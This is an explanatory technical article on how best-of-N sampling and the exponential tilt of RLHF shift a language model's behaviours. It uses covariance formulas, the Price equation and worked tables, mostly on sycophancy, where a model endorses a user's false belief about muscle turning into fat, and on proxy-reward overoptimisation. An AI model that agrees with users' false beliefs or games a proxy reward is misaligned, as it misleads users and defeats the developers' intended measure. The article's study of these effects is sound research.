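# How optimising against a learned reward raises or lowers a behaviour

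## Reward models, best-of-N and reward-weighted sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one each time someone runs it. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually shift those probabilities, often by scoring responses with a second model and favouring the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, works this way. So does best-of-N sampling, a simpler method that draws several responses and shows the user only the one with the best score.

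Favouring high-scoring responses may make responses longer or more confident, and may make the model less willing to tell users that they are wrong. Developers intend only some of these changes, but all of them depend on how the score relates to the *base policy*, which is the model's distribution over responses to a prompt before any optimisation against the score.

### How comparisons become a score

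A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such choices to give each response a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a language model's final internal state. The layer outputs a single number for the prompt and response together.

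The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of zero would give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

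Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce a loss summed over all the recorded choices. Each choice contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. With the scores above, a rater who picked A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picked B adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1. A score gap therefore estimates only the log-odds that raters choose one response over another.

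The score is only a *proxy reward*, because the gap comes out at 1 whether those 73 raters checked the facts or liked the longer answer. The *true reward* is the quality the developers hoped to measure. Experimenters usually use a checkable answer or a larger "gold" reward model in its place.

Sparse comparison data adds to the problem. The Bradley-Terry model came from matching players in games, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that only a limited number of responses are ever compared in reward modelling. The reward model has to extrapolate to score any other response.

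A unit test or proof checker can provide a reward without raters by marking an answer right or wrong. If such a reward favours bad answers, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, would call that a fault in the specification. A learned reward that favours bad answers may instead accurately reflect what raters liked.

### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N* is the plainest way to use a reward model:

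1. Draw N responses to the prompt, independently, from the base policy.
2. Score each of them with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

If best-of-N sampling draws four answers and the reward model scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The method doesn't change the model, but it takes N times as much computation to produce each answer the user sees.

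*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution over responses that best-of-N sampling produces when no two responses have the same score. The probability of returning a given response is the probability that all N draws score at or below it, minus the probability that all N score strictly below it.

A simpler form holds when there are very many responses, each of them improbable. If u is a response's *reward quantile*, the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher, then best-of-N multiplies the response's base probability by N × u^(N−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) sets out this result. At N = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely as before, and a response at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times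 as likely. The median response falls to about one two-thousandth of its former probability. Only responses in roughly the top 17% become more likely.

The multiplier depends only on rank, so rescaling the reward has no effect on best-of-N as long as the ranking stays the same. Under the same reward, the best-of-N pick scores higher than a fresh sample from the base policy with probability N/(N+1), which is 94% at N = 16.

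### How far selection moves the model

The usual measure of distance from the base policy is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always returned one response that had a 5% chance under the base policy, the divergence would be about 3 nats.

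For best-of-N the sum is short. The logarithm of the multiplier is log N + (N−1) log u, and among the selected responses log u averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

log N − (N−1)/N

This comes to 0.19 nats at N = 2, about 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though much of the earlier literature treated it as exact. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. For any N, best-of-N can at most return the good output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the N draws, which is normal for long answers but may not hold for a yes-or-no question.

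KL divergence limits how much a property can change. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that the average of a reward between 0 and R cannot rise by more than R times the square root of half the divergence. The same inequality covers increases and decreases in any bounded property. At N = 2, the share of responses with a given feature can therefore change by at most 31 percentage points. At N = 16 the limit is 96 points, which rules out almost nothing. The limit does not predict whether the share will rise or fall at any N.

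### The exponential tilt

Best-of-N is one member of a family. *Reward-weighted sampling* covers any rule that multiplies base probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, or at least never shrinks, and then rescales them so that they sum to one. The member that matters most for training is the *exponential tilt*, with the factor exp(beta × reward):

new probability = base probability × exp(beta × reward) / Z

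Here Z is the base policy's average of exp(beta × reward), which rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. At beta = 0 the result is the base policy, and as beta grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. N and beta both control *selection strength*. Notation varies between papers. Gui and colleagues attach beta to the penalty, so a large beta in their formulas means weak selection.

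The tilt is important because it is the exact solution to the problem that RLHF poses. Developers want high reward without straying far from the base policy, so they maximise

average reward − KL divergence from the base policy / beta

For any candidate policy, this expression equals (log Z − KL divergence of the candidate from the tilt) / beta. Log Z does not depend on the candidate, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilt is the unique maximum. Real training only approximates it. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimise towards this solution, and come near it if they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model.

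*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a toy example in which best-of-n and the tilt treat the same three responses differently. The common response is bad. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilt that reaches the same average reward, at a beta of about 2.3.

| | Response 1 (reward 0.016) | Response 2 (reward 0.164) | Response 3 (reward 0.820) | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
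|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 31.6% | 49.8% | 18.5% | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Exponential tilt | 55.3% | 20.8% | 23.9% | 0.239 | 0.21 |

The tilt reaches the same reward as best-of-4 with half the divergence, as an exact optimum should. But best-of-4 more than doubles the middle response's share because that response ranks second of three, while the tilt barely changes its share because its score is poor. A feature found only in that response would therefore become much more common under best-of-4 but stay about as common under the tilt.

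Best-of-N performs much better with realistic numbers of responses. Gui and colleagues judge policies by how often their responses beat the base policy's, rather than by raw score. They find that best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of the best possible for the same divergence from the base policy.

### Relatives

*Soft best-of-N* draws N responses, as best-of-N does, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(beta × reward). A very large beta recovers ordinary best-of-N, and a beta of zero recovers the base policy. If beta stays fixed while N grows, the result approaches the exponential tilt, and its divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The number of draws needed depends heavily on beta. For 16 draws and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on this divergence in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is within 0.02 nats at beta = 1,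 but 344 nats at beta = 10, which is too loose to be useful.

Developers can also train the model to produce the kind of responses that selection would pick. In *rejection sampling*, as Lambert describes it, they generate several responses to each training prompt, rank them with the reward model, and fine-tune the model on only the highest-ranked ones, using the same loss as for human-written examples. If they keep the best of N for every prompt, the ideal result is a model whose single responses follow the best-of-N distribution. Gui and colleagues found that in practice this took a lot of data and brought only marginal gains over the starting model. They got better results with a method that trains on the worst of the N responses as well as the best.

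### Where developers use these methods

RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes three kinds of training: instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF, with its learned reward and KL penalty, is the dominant method of preference fine-tuning. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented tools for preference fine-tuning, and developers may apply it after any of the three kinds of training.

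Best-of-N is now used mainly when a model answers a query. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. The Interconnects post *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments in which its researchers sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by majority vote, by asking another language model to check the work, or with a learned scoring function. Only the method with the scoring function is best-of-N against a learned reward.

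In OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, a coding agent makes several attempts at a software problem and a trained critic picks one. Choosing among five attempts raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4%. These scores are old, but they show how much selection can add when the critic is good enough.

### Which way does a property move?

Selection can raise or lower the average of a measurable feature g of a response, such as its length or whether it contains an error. Either can happen even within a single set of responses. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the base policy gives four answers with equal probability.

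| Score | Length in words | Spelling mistake? | Chance under base policy | Chance under best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | yes | 25% | 6.25% |
| 0.3 | 90 | no | 25% | 18.75% |
| 0.5 | 80 | yes | 25% | 31.25% |
| 0.7 | 150 | no | 25% | 43.75% |

Best-of-2 raises the average length from 90 words to 110 and cuts the share of answers with a spelling mistake from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody asked for either change. If the reward model ranked the same four answers in the opposite order, best-of-2 would lower the average length to 70 words and raise the share with a spelling mistake to 62.5%. The direction of each change depends on how the property varies with the score among the base policy's responses.

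A property may also barely change. On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 beat the base model in most comparisons, while average length stayed nearly the same.

When g is the property that the reward was meant to measure, selection may stop improving it. This warning is known as Goodhart's law, often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point in a 1975 article on monetary policy, about statistical regularities that collapse once a government uses them for control. The familiar wording comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Aminian and colleagues list the law as another name for overoptimisation, in which optimising the proxy reward harder makes the true reward worse.

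## The covariance that decides the direction

Selection raises the average of a property when responses with more of it tend to get more weight, and lowers the average when they tend to get less. Shapira and colleagues turned this into an exact rule based on a *covariance*, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. A covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if either never varies.

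The rule applies to any property g, but Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a false belief the user has signalled. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can, which is false. Suppose the base policy has four possible answers to this prompt, and the reward model gives two points for warmth and one for agreement.

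| Answer | Reward | Base policy | Tilt, beta = 0.1 | Tilt, beta = 1 | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 3 | 20% | 23.6% | 60.8% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Agrees curtly | 1 | 30% | 28.9% | 12.3% | 27% | 12.2% |
| Corrects warmly | 2 | 20% | 21.3% | 22.4% | 28% | 28.0% |
| Corrects curtly | 0 | 30% | 26.2% | 4.5% | 9% | 0.8% |
| All agreeing answers | | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 63% | 71.2% |

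Agreement becomes more common under both methods, even though curt agreement becomes rarer.

### The shift under the exponential tilt

Fix one prompt, and let E[ ] stand for an average over the base policy's responses to it. Write w for the factor exp(beta × r), where r is the proxy reward. The tilt multiplies each base probability by w/Z, and Z is E[w]. The change in the average of g then takes three steps:

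1. Under the tilt, the average of g is E[g × w] / Z.
2. Subtracting the base policy's average, E[g], leaves (E[g × w] − E[g] × Z) / Z.
3. Since Z is E[w], the numerator is E[g × w] − E[g] × E[w], which is the covariance of g and w.

This is Theorem 1 in the paper:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(beta × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken under the base policy, and the result is exact at every beta. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance alone determines whether the behaviour rises or falls.

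We can check the table at beta = 1 by setting g to 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The factors for rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 0 are 20.09, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and their average under the base policy is 6.61. The agreeing answers contribute 0.2 × 20.09 + 0.3 × 2.72, or 4.83, to that average. The covariance is 4.83 − 0.5 × 6.61, or about 1.53. Dividing it by 6.61 gives 0.231, so agreement rises by 23.1 percentage points.

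Adding 100 to every reward would multiply the covariance and Z by the same number, so here too only the gaps between scores matter.

The formula needs only responses from the base policy and their scores, so developers can apply it before training. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for robots trained against learned visual rewards, reweighting the initial policy's attempts at a task to predict which failures training will amplify.

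### What a little more selection does

Theorem 1 compares the tilted policy with the base policy. A developer who has already applied some selection may want to know what a little more would do. Differentiating E[g × w] / Z with respect to beta answers that. The derivative of w is r × w, so the quotient rule gives

E[g × r × w] / Z − (E[g × w] / Z) × (E[r × w] / Z)

Each fraction is an average under the tilted policy at that beta, so the whole expression is the covariance of g and r under that policy.

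At beta = 0 the policy is the base policy. In the example, E[g × r] is 0.9 and E[g] × E[r] is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so the covariance is 0.25. Agreement should rise by about 2.5 points at beta = 0.1, as it does in the table. By beta = 1 the covariance has fallen to 0.197, because 73% of answers already agree and fewer disagreeing answers remain to change. Extending the initial slope to beta = 1 would give 75% instead of 73%.

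In Theorem 2, Shapira and colleagues use the derivative to prove that if the covariance of g and r under the base policy is positive on average across prompts, every tilt up to some positive beta raises the average of g. The theorem does not give the size of that beta. At larger values, the covariance under the tilted policy may change sign, and the average of g may start to fall.

The average reward can't reverse in this way, because putting r in place of g turns the covariance into the variance of r, which is never negative. In the example, the average reward initially rises at 1.21 points per unit of beta. A developer who watches only the proxy reward will see improvement at every strength of the tilt, whatever happens to other properties.

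### The shift under best-of-N

Best-of-N needs a different argument, because its weights depend on rank. Let U be a response's reward quantile. A draw with quantile U wins if the other N−1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1). By symmetry, each of the N draws contributes equally to the winner's average of g, so that average is N × E[g × U^(N−1)].

Now set g to 1 for every response. The average must then be 1, so N × E[U^(N−1)] = 1, and the base policy's average E[g] can be written as N × E[g] × E[U^(N−1)]. Subtracting gives Theorem 3:

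change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The formula works for numerical properties too. In the wine-stain example, best-of-2 multiplied the probabilities of the four answers by 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The covariance of length and multiplier is 20, which matches the 20-word rise in average length.

With only four possible answers, two draws will often produce the same one, but Theorem 3 assumes that a single draw wins. We can break ties by giving each answer a stretch of the quantile scale as long as its probability, and placing each draw at a random point within its answer's stretch. Curt corrections take 0 to 0.3, curt agreement 0.3 to 0.6, warm corrections 0.6 to 0.8, and warm agreement 0.8 to 1. The chance of returning an answer is then the top of its stretch to the power N minus the bottom to the power N, which is the exact rule that Beirami and colleagues proved. At N =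 2, the chance is 0.6² − 0.3² = 0.27 for curt agreement and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for warm agreement, so agreement has a 63% chance in total. At N = 4, the total is 71.2%.

### Properties a response either has or lacks

Many properties are yes-or-no, as agreement is here. Let p be the share of the base policy's responses that have the property. Let m₁ be the average weight of those responses and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Then E[g × w] is p × m₁, and E[w] is p × m₁ + (1−p) × m₀. Putting these into the covariance leaves

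change in share = p × (1−p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

For best-of-N, the weights N × U^(N−1) already average 1, so there is no need to divide by Z. In the example at N = 4, agreeing answers have an average weight of 1.42 and correcting answers 0.58. A quarter of this 0.84 gap is 0.21, which raises agreement from 50% to 71%.

When beta is small, exp(beta × r) is close to 1 + beta × r. The gap in average weight is then close to beta times the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward of responses with the property minus the average reward of those without it. In the example, the averages are 1.8 and 0.8, so the mean reward gap is 1. Multiplying it by p × (1−p) gives the covariance of 0.25 again.

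Swapping the two groups' rewards makes agreement fall instead of rise. If the correcting answers score 3 and 1 and the agreeing ones 2 and 0, the mean reward gap is −1 and the covariance is −0.25. Agreement falls to 47.5% at beta = 0.1 and 26.9% at beta = 1, and to 37% under best-of-2 and 28.8% under best-of-4.

The gap in mean reward indicates whether a weak tilt raises or lowers a behaviour, but it can give the wrong direction for best-of-N, even at N = 2. For a yes-or-no property with starting frequency p, Theorem 3 gives the change at N = 2 as p × (1−p) × (2q − 1), where q is the chance that a random response with the property outscores a random one without it. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 80% of agreeing answers score 0 and 20% score 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 2 against 1, but outscore correcting answers only 20% of the time. Starting from 50%, a tilt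 of beta = 0.1 raises agreement to 55%, while best-of-2 lowers it to 35%. Someone planning to use best-of-2 should therefore compare win rates rather than mean rewards.

### Why a property the model always or never shows can't move

If p is 0 or 1, then p × (1−p) is 0 and the share does not change, however strongly the reward favours the property. Selection multiplies existing probabilities, so a share of 0 stays at 0. If every response has the property, there are no responses without it that could gain probability, so the share stays at 1.

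Between these extremes, the tilt multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no property by m₁/m₀. The next table varies how often the base policy agrees but keeps the example's rewards and its mix of warm and curt answers on each side, so the odds ratio is exp(beta) in every row.

| Base share | p × (1−p) | Share at beta = 0.1 | Share at beta = 1 | Share at beta = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
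| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.1% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shapira and colleagues write that when the base policy is confident regardless of the user's stance, p × (1−p) is close to zero and the amplification effectively disappears. This is accurate for weak selection but understates the effect of strong selection. As the row for 1% shows, a model that almost never agrees can end up agreeing almost always.

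*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same covariance rule in a form that explains the jump. The logarithm of a share p changes at a rate equal to the covariance divided by p. For a yes-or-no property, this rate is (1−p) times the current mean reward gap. While the property is rare, 1−p is close to 1, so its share compounds at a nearly steady rate as long as the gap stays the same.

Best-of-N has a firmer limit because it can return a response with the property only if at least one of the N draws has it. The new share therefore can't exceed 1 − (1−p)^N, where p is the base share. If p is 1%, the limit is about 15% at N = 16.

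### The reward need not cause the change

In the muscle example, the reward model directly gives higher scores to agreement. The covariance would still be positive if the model scored only warmth and the base policy's agreeing answers happened to be warmer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested this in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. Their policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait that was more common among good actions in some runs and among bad actions in others. They trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses per prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Training made the policy choose actions with the trait more often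 when the trait was more common among good actions, and less often when it was more common among bad ones.

Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

### Only differences within a prompt count

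The derivations above all fix one prompt. Optimisation selects among responses to the same prompt and does not affect which prompts users send. A property therefore does not become more frequent merely because it is common on prompts where every response scores well.

Pooling responses from different prompts can give the covariance the wrong sign. Suppose that on one prompt the model agrees 90% of the time, with a reward of 5 for agreeing and 6 for correcting. On a second prompt it agrees 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 1. Agreeing scores one point less than correcting on each prompt, so optimising at beta = 1 lowers agreement from 90% to 77% on the first and from 10% to 4% on the second. But across both prompts, agreeing responses average 4.5 and correcting ones 1.5, so the pooled covariance is positive.

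The effect on a whole set of prompts is the average of Cov(g, exp(beta × r)) / Z, calculated separately for each prompt. This average can hide increases in agreement on some prompts and decreases on others.

### What the result assumes

Theorem 3 assumes that the N draws are independent. Otherwise the chance that the other draws all score no higher isn't U^(N−1). If the second of two draws always copied the first, best-of-2 would leave agreement at 50%. If it did so half the time, agreement would reach 56.5% instead of 63%. A developer who asks a model for four different answers in a single reply doesn't get independent draws, because each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones.

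The theorem also assumes that no draws tie for the highest score. In the muscle example, ignoring this and giving every draw its answer's full quantile would overstate the shift at N = 4 as 30.9 points instead of 21.2. At N = 10 it would predict that 138% of answers agree, when the correct figure is 90%. When different answers tie, the result also depends on how ties are broken. If a unit test gives every working program a score of 1, the tie-breaking rule decides which one the user gets, and a rule that prefers the shortest program in effect adds a reward for brevity.

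Both formulas treat the reward as fixed. If developers retrain the reward model partway through, the covariance calculated at the start no longer determines the total change. In the muscle example, tilting by beta = 0.5 with the original scores and then by another 0.5 with the swapped scores would leave agreement at exactly 50%.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the policy can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately, which is its hardest condition to meet in training. A neural network can't do this, because the same parameters produce all its responses. Soubki and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so a policy that could treat each question separately would learn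 to follow wrong suggestions less. But when the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, what the model learned from the right suggestions carried over to the wrong ones, and it ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation.

Even a policy with that freedom may not follow the path of the tilt. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a policy with one adjustable score per option and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Under plain gradient ascent, each score changes in proportion to the option's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Increasing beta in the tilt changes the scores without the probability factor. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, also removes that factor.

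The factor can reverse the initial direction. In the earlier case, correcting answers score 1 and agreeing answers score either 0 or 10. Suppose the policy gives the correcting answer a probability of 50%, the agreeing answer that scores 0 a probability of 40%, and the agreeing answer that scores 10 a probability of 10%. The tilt raises agreement from the start. Plain gradient ascent at first lowers it slightly, because the factor cuts the push on the answer that scores 10 to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. With a KL penalty and enough steps, gradient ascent would still approach the tilt, but developers who stopped early might see agreement fall.

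### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have had a formula of this shape since 1970, when George Price published what is now called the *Price equation*. It describes how the average of a trait changes between parents and offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be a parent's trait value, and let w be its *fitness*, the share of the next generation that descends from it divided by its share of the present one. Fitness then averages 1, and

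change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz]

where Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. Biologists call the first term *selection* and the second *transmission*.

For responses, each parent becomes a response, and its fitness becomes the factor by which selection multiplies the response's probability. This factor is exp(beta × r)/Z for the tilt and N × U^(N−1) for best-of-N, and both average 1. The selection term is then Theorem 1 for the tilt and Theorem 3 for best-of-N.

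The yes-or-no case also has a counterpart in *The Price equation program* (2018), which labels each individual 0 or 1 by type and shows that the frequency of type 1 changes by the covariance of fitness and type. Gardner explains that the selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. For a 0-or-1 trait, the variance is p × (1−p), where p is the frequency of type 1, and the slope is the gap in average fitness between the two types. The p × (1−p) factor is therefore the variation that selection acts on.

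The transmission term is zero for properties of the text, because an answer that agrees with the user still agrees whichever version of the model produces it. This isn't guaranteed for features of a model's internal activations, which Soubki and colleagues also tracked, because training can change them even when the text stays the same. To keep the term at zero, they measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers above it. Over 20 training steps on arithmetic word problems, features generally increased if they had correlated positively with reward at the start and decreased if they had correlated negatively. Most of the change happened within three to five steps.

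The likeness is weaker when it comes to prediction. The Price equation defines fitness as whatever growth took place, so it holds for any change, including one caused by luck. Gardner calls it an identity rather than a prediction. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation to methods from Bayesian updating to gradient descent, and he too describes it as notation for splitting a change into parts. Shapira and colleagues make a stronger claim. They specify the multiplier in advance from the reward and the selection strength, so their formulas can be wrong about a real training run, as the arithmetic experiment shows.

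In the same experiment, the Price equation matched the final change in how far suggestions swayed the model to within 0.033. Soubki and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of responses before and after each update to get this result. The close match shows that they measured the change accurately but, as they acknowledge, they could not have used this method to forecast it before training.

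The covariance in one generation doesn't determine the covariance in the next, so the equation alone can't predict change over several generations. Biologists call this problem *dynamical insufficiency*, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes it for songs that musicians pass on to one another. For a fixed reward, the exponential tilt avoids this problem if we know the joint distribution of g and r under the base policy, because that distribution determines the average of g at every beta. The initial covariance alone doesn't determine these averages.

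Biologists can split the selection term into a part within groups and a part between groups. Both parts count because a successful group can contribute more offspring to the next generation. Prompts don't compete this way, so for a fixed set of prompts only the part within each prompt remains.

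## Why the direction can reverse as selection gets stronger

With the same reward model and base policy, a behaviour can become more common under weak selection and rarer under strong selection. A small N or beta shifts weight at every level of reward, so the direction depends on how the behaviour correlates with reward across all responses. A large N or beta puts nearly all the weight on the few highest-scoring responses, which may show the behaviour more or less often than the rest.

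### A reversal in numbers

In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreement first rises and then falls as the exponential tilt, which weights each response by exp(beta × reward), gets stronger. Every agreeing response scores 1. Most correcting responses score 0, but a small fraction η of them score R, which is greater than 1. If η × R is below 1, the agreeing responses have the higher average reward, so a weak tilt raises agreement. But as beta increases, exp(beta × R) grows faster than exp(beta), so the rare high-scoring corrections eventually outweigh the agreeing responses and agreement falls.

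For example, suppose a user again thinks that muscle turns into fat, and let η = 0.1 and R = 3. Half of the base policy's answers agree and score 1. Another 45% contradict the user without giving a reason and score 0. The last 5% explain what happens to unused muscle and score 3. The mean reward is 1 for agreeing answers and 0.3 for correcting answers, a gap of 0.7 in favour of agreement. The table shows what best-of-N returns, with ties broken at random.

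| N | Bare correction (reward 0) | Agreement (reward 1) | Explained correction (reward 3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4% | 77% | 19% | 1.33 |
| 8 | under 1% | 66% | 34% | 1.67 |
| 16 | under 1% | 44% | 56% | 2.12 |
| 32 | under 1% | 19% | 81% | 2.61 |
| 64 | under 1% | 4% | 96% | 2.92 |

Agreement peaks at N = 4 and drops below its starting share at N = 14. The user sees a bare correction only if every draw is one, so the first few draws mostly remove bare corrections, and agreement takes over most of their share. By N = 4 few bare corrections are left to replace, but an explained correction wins whenever at least one draw produces it. The chance of that keeps growing with N, which reduces agreement's share. The average reward keeps rising throughout, as it does under the tilt.

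For the tilt, agreeing answers have a weight of exp(beta) and correcting answers an average weight of 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(3 × beta). If x stands for exp(beta), the two are equal when

x³ − 10x + 9 = (x − 1)(x² + x − 9) = 0

The root x = 1 is the base policy. The other positive root is about 2.54, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.93. Agreement peaks at 55% at a beta of about 0.5, returns to its base share of 50% at 0.93 and falls to 15% at a beta of 2. The covariance of agreement and reward under the tilted policy becomes negative at the peak, well before agreement falls below its base share.

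The size of the top reward affects only the tilt. If explained corrections scored 1.5 instead of 3, the ranking and the best-of-N shares would not change, but agreement's share under the tilt would stay above its base share until beta reached about 4.6.

Real reward scores may have the uneven tails required for such a reversal. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each of three randomly chosen prompts, and found that the distributions were skewed to varying degrees. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often such skew would reverse a behaviour.

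### The quantile curve

For best-of-N, the *quantile curve* Q(u) is enough to predict a reversal. It is the average value of a property among responses at reward quantile u. In the example, Q for agreement is 0 up to the 45th percentile, 1 from there to the 95th, and 0 above that.

Weighting Q(u) by the best-of-N multiplier gives the average of the property after selection:

average of g under best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

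This is the average from the proof of Theorem 3, with responses grouped by quantile. *Whether or Where?* (Cheng Gui, Shao et al., 2026) treats the identity as standard and bases its analysis of best-of-N on it. In the example, the integral for agreement is 0.95^N − 0.45^N, which gives the agreement column of the table.

As N grows, the curve stays the same and only the weight N × u^(N−1) changes. At N = 1 the weight is flat. At N = 2 it rises in a straight line, with 19% of the total on the top tenth of responses and 1% on the bottom tenth. At N = 64 about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile.

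The same curve applies for every N, so a developer doesn't need a separate experiment for each. With K scored and labelled responses to a prompt, they can calculate the expected result of drawing N without replacement and keeping the one with the highest score, for any N up to K. The response ranked j from the bottom is kept if it is drawn and the other N−1 all come from the j−1 responses below it, which has probability C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

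### How many times the direction can change

One more draw changes the result only if it beats the best of the first N. The winner moves from below a given quantile u to above it if the first N draws all fall below u, which has probability u^N, and the new draw lands above u, which has probability 1−u. The extra draw therefore makes an upward step in Q at u add u^N × (1−u) times the step's height to the average of the property, and a downward step of the same height subtract that amount.

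Agreement has an upward step at 0.45 and a downward step at 0.95, so the change from N to N+1 is

0.55 × 0.45^N − 0.05 × 0.95^N

From N = 3 to N = 4, the upward step adds 5.0 percentage points to agreement and the downward step removes 4.3. From N = 4 to N = 5, the upward step adds 2.3 points and the downward step removes 4.1, so agreement starts to fall. Each further draw multiplies the ratio of loss to gain by 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1, so agreement keeps falling as N increases.

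Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than Q (the *shape theorem*). Their proof resembles the one for Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have. If Q changes direction k times, the change in the curve from N to N+1 is a sum of terms in u^N that are positive where Q rises and negative where it falls.

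1. Let c be the last quantile at which the terms change sign, and divide the whole sum by c^N. This leaves its zeros where they were.
2. Treat N as a continuous number and differentiate. This multiplies each term by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. Every term below c switches sign and every term above c keeps its sign, so the last sign change disappears.
3. Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative has a zero. The original sum therefore has at most one more zero than the derivative.
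4. After k repetitions all the terms have the same sign, and their sum is never zero. The original sum therefore has at most k zeros, and the best-of-N curve can change direction at most k times.

If Q never falls, more draws never make the property less common. If Q rises and then falls, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak. Once N is large enough, the curve moves in the same direction as the last stretch of Q and approaches Q's value at the highest reward.

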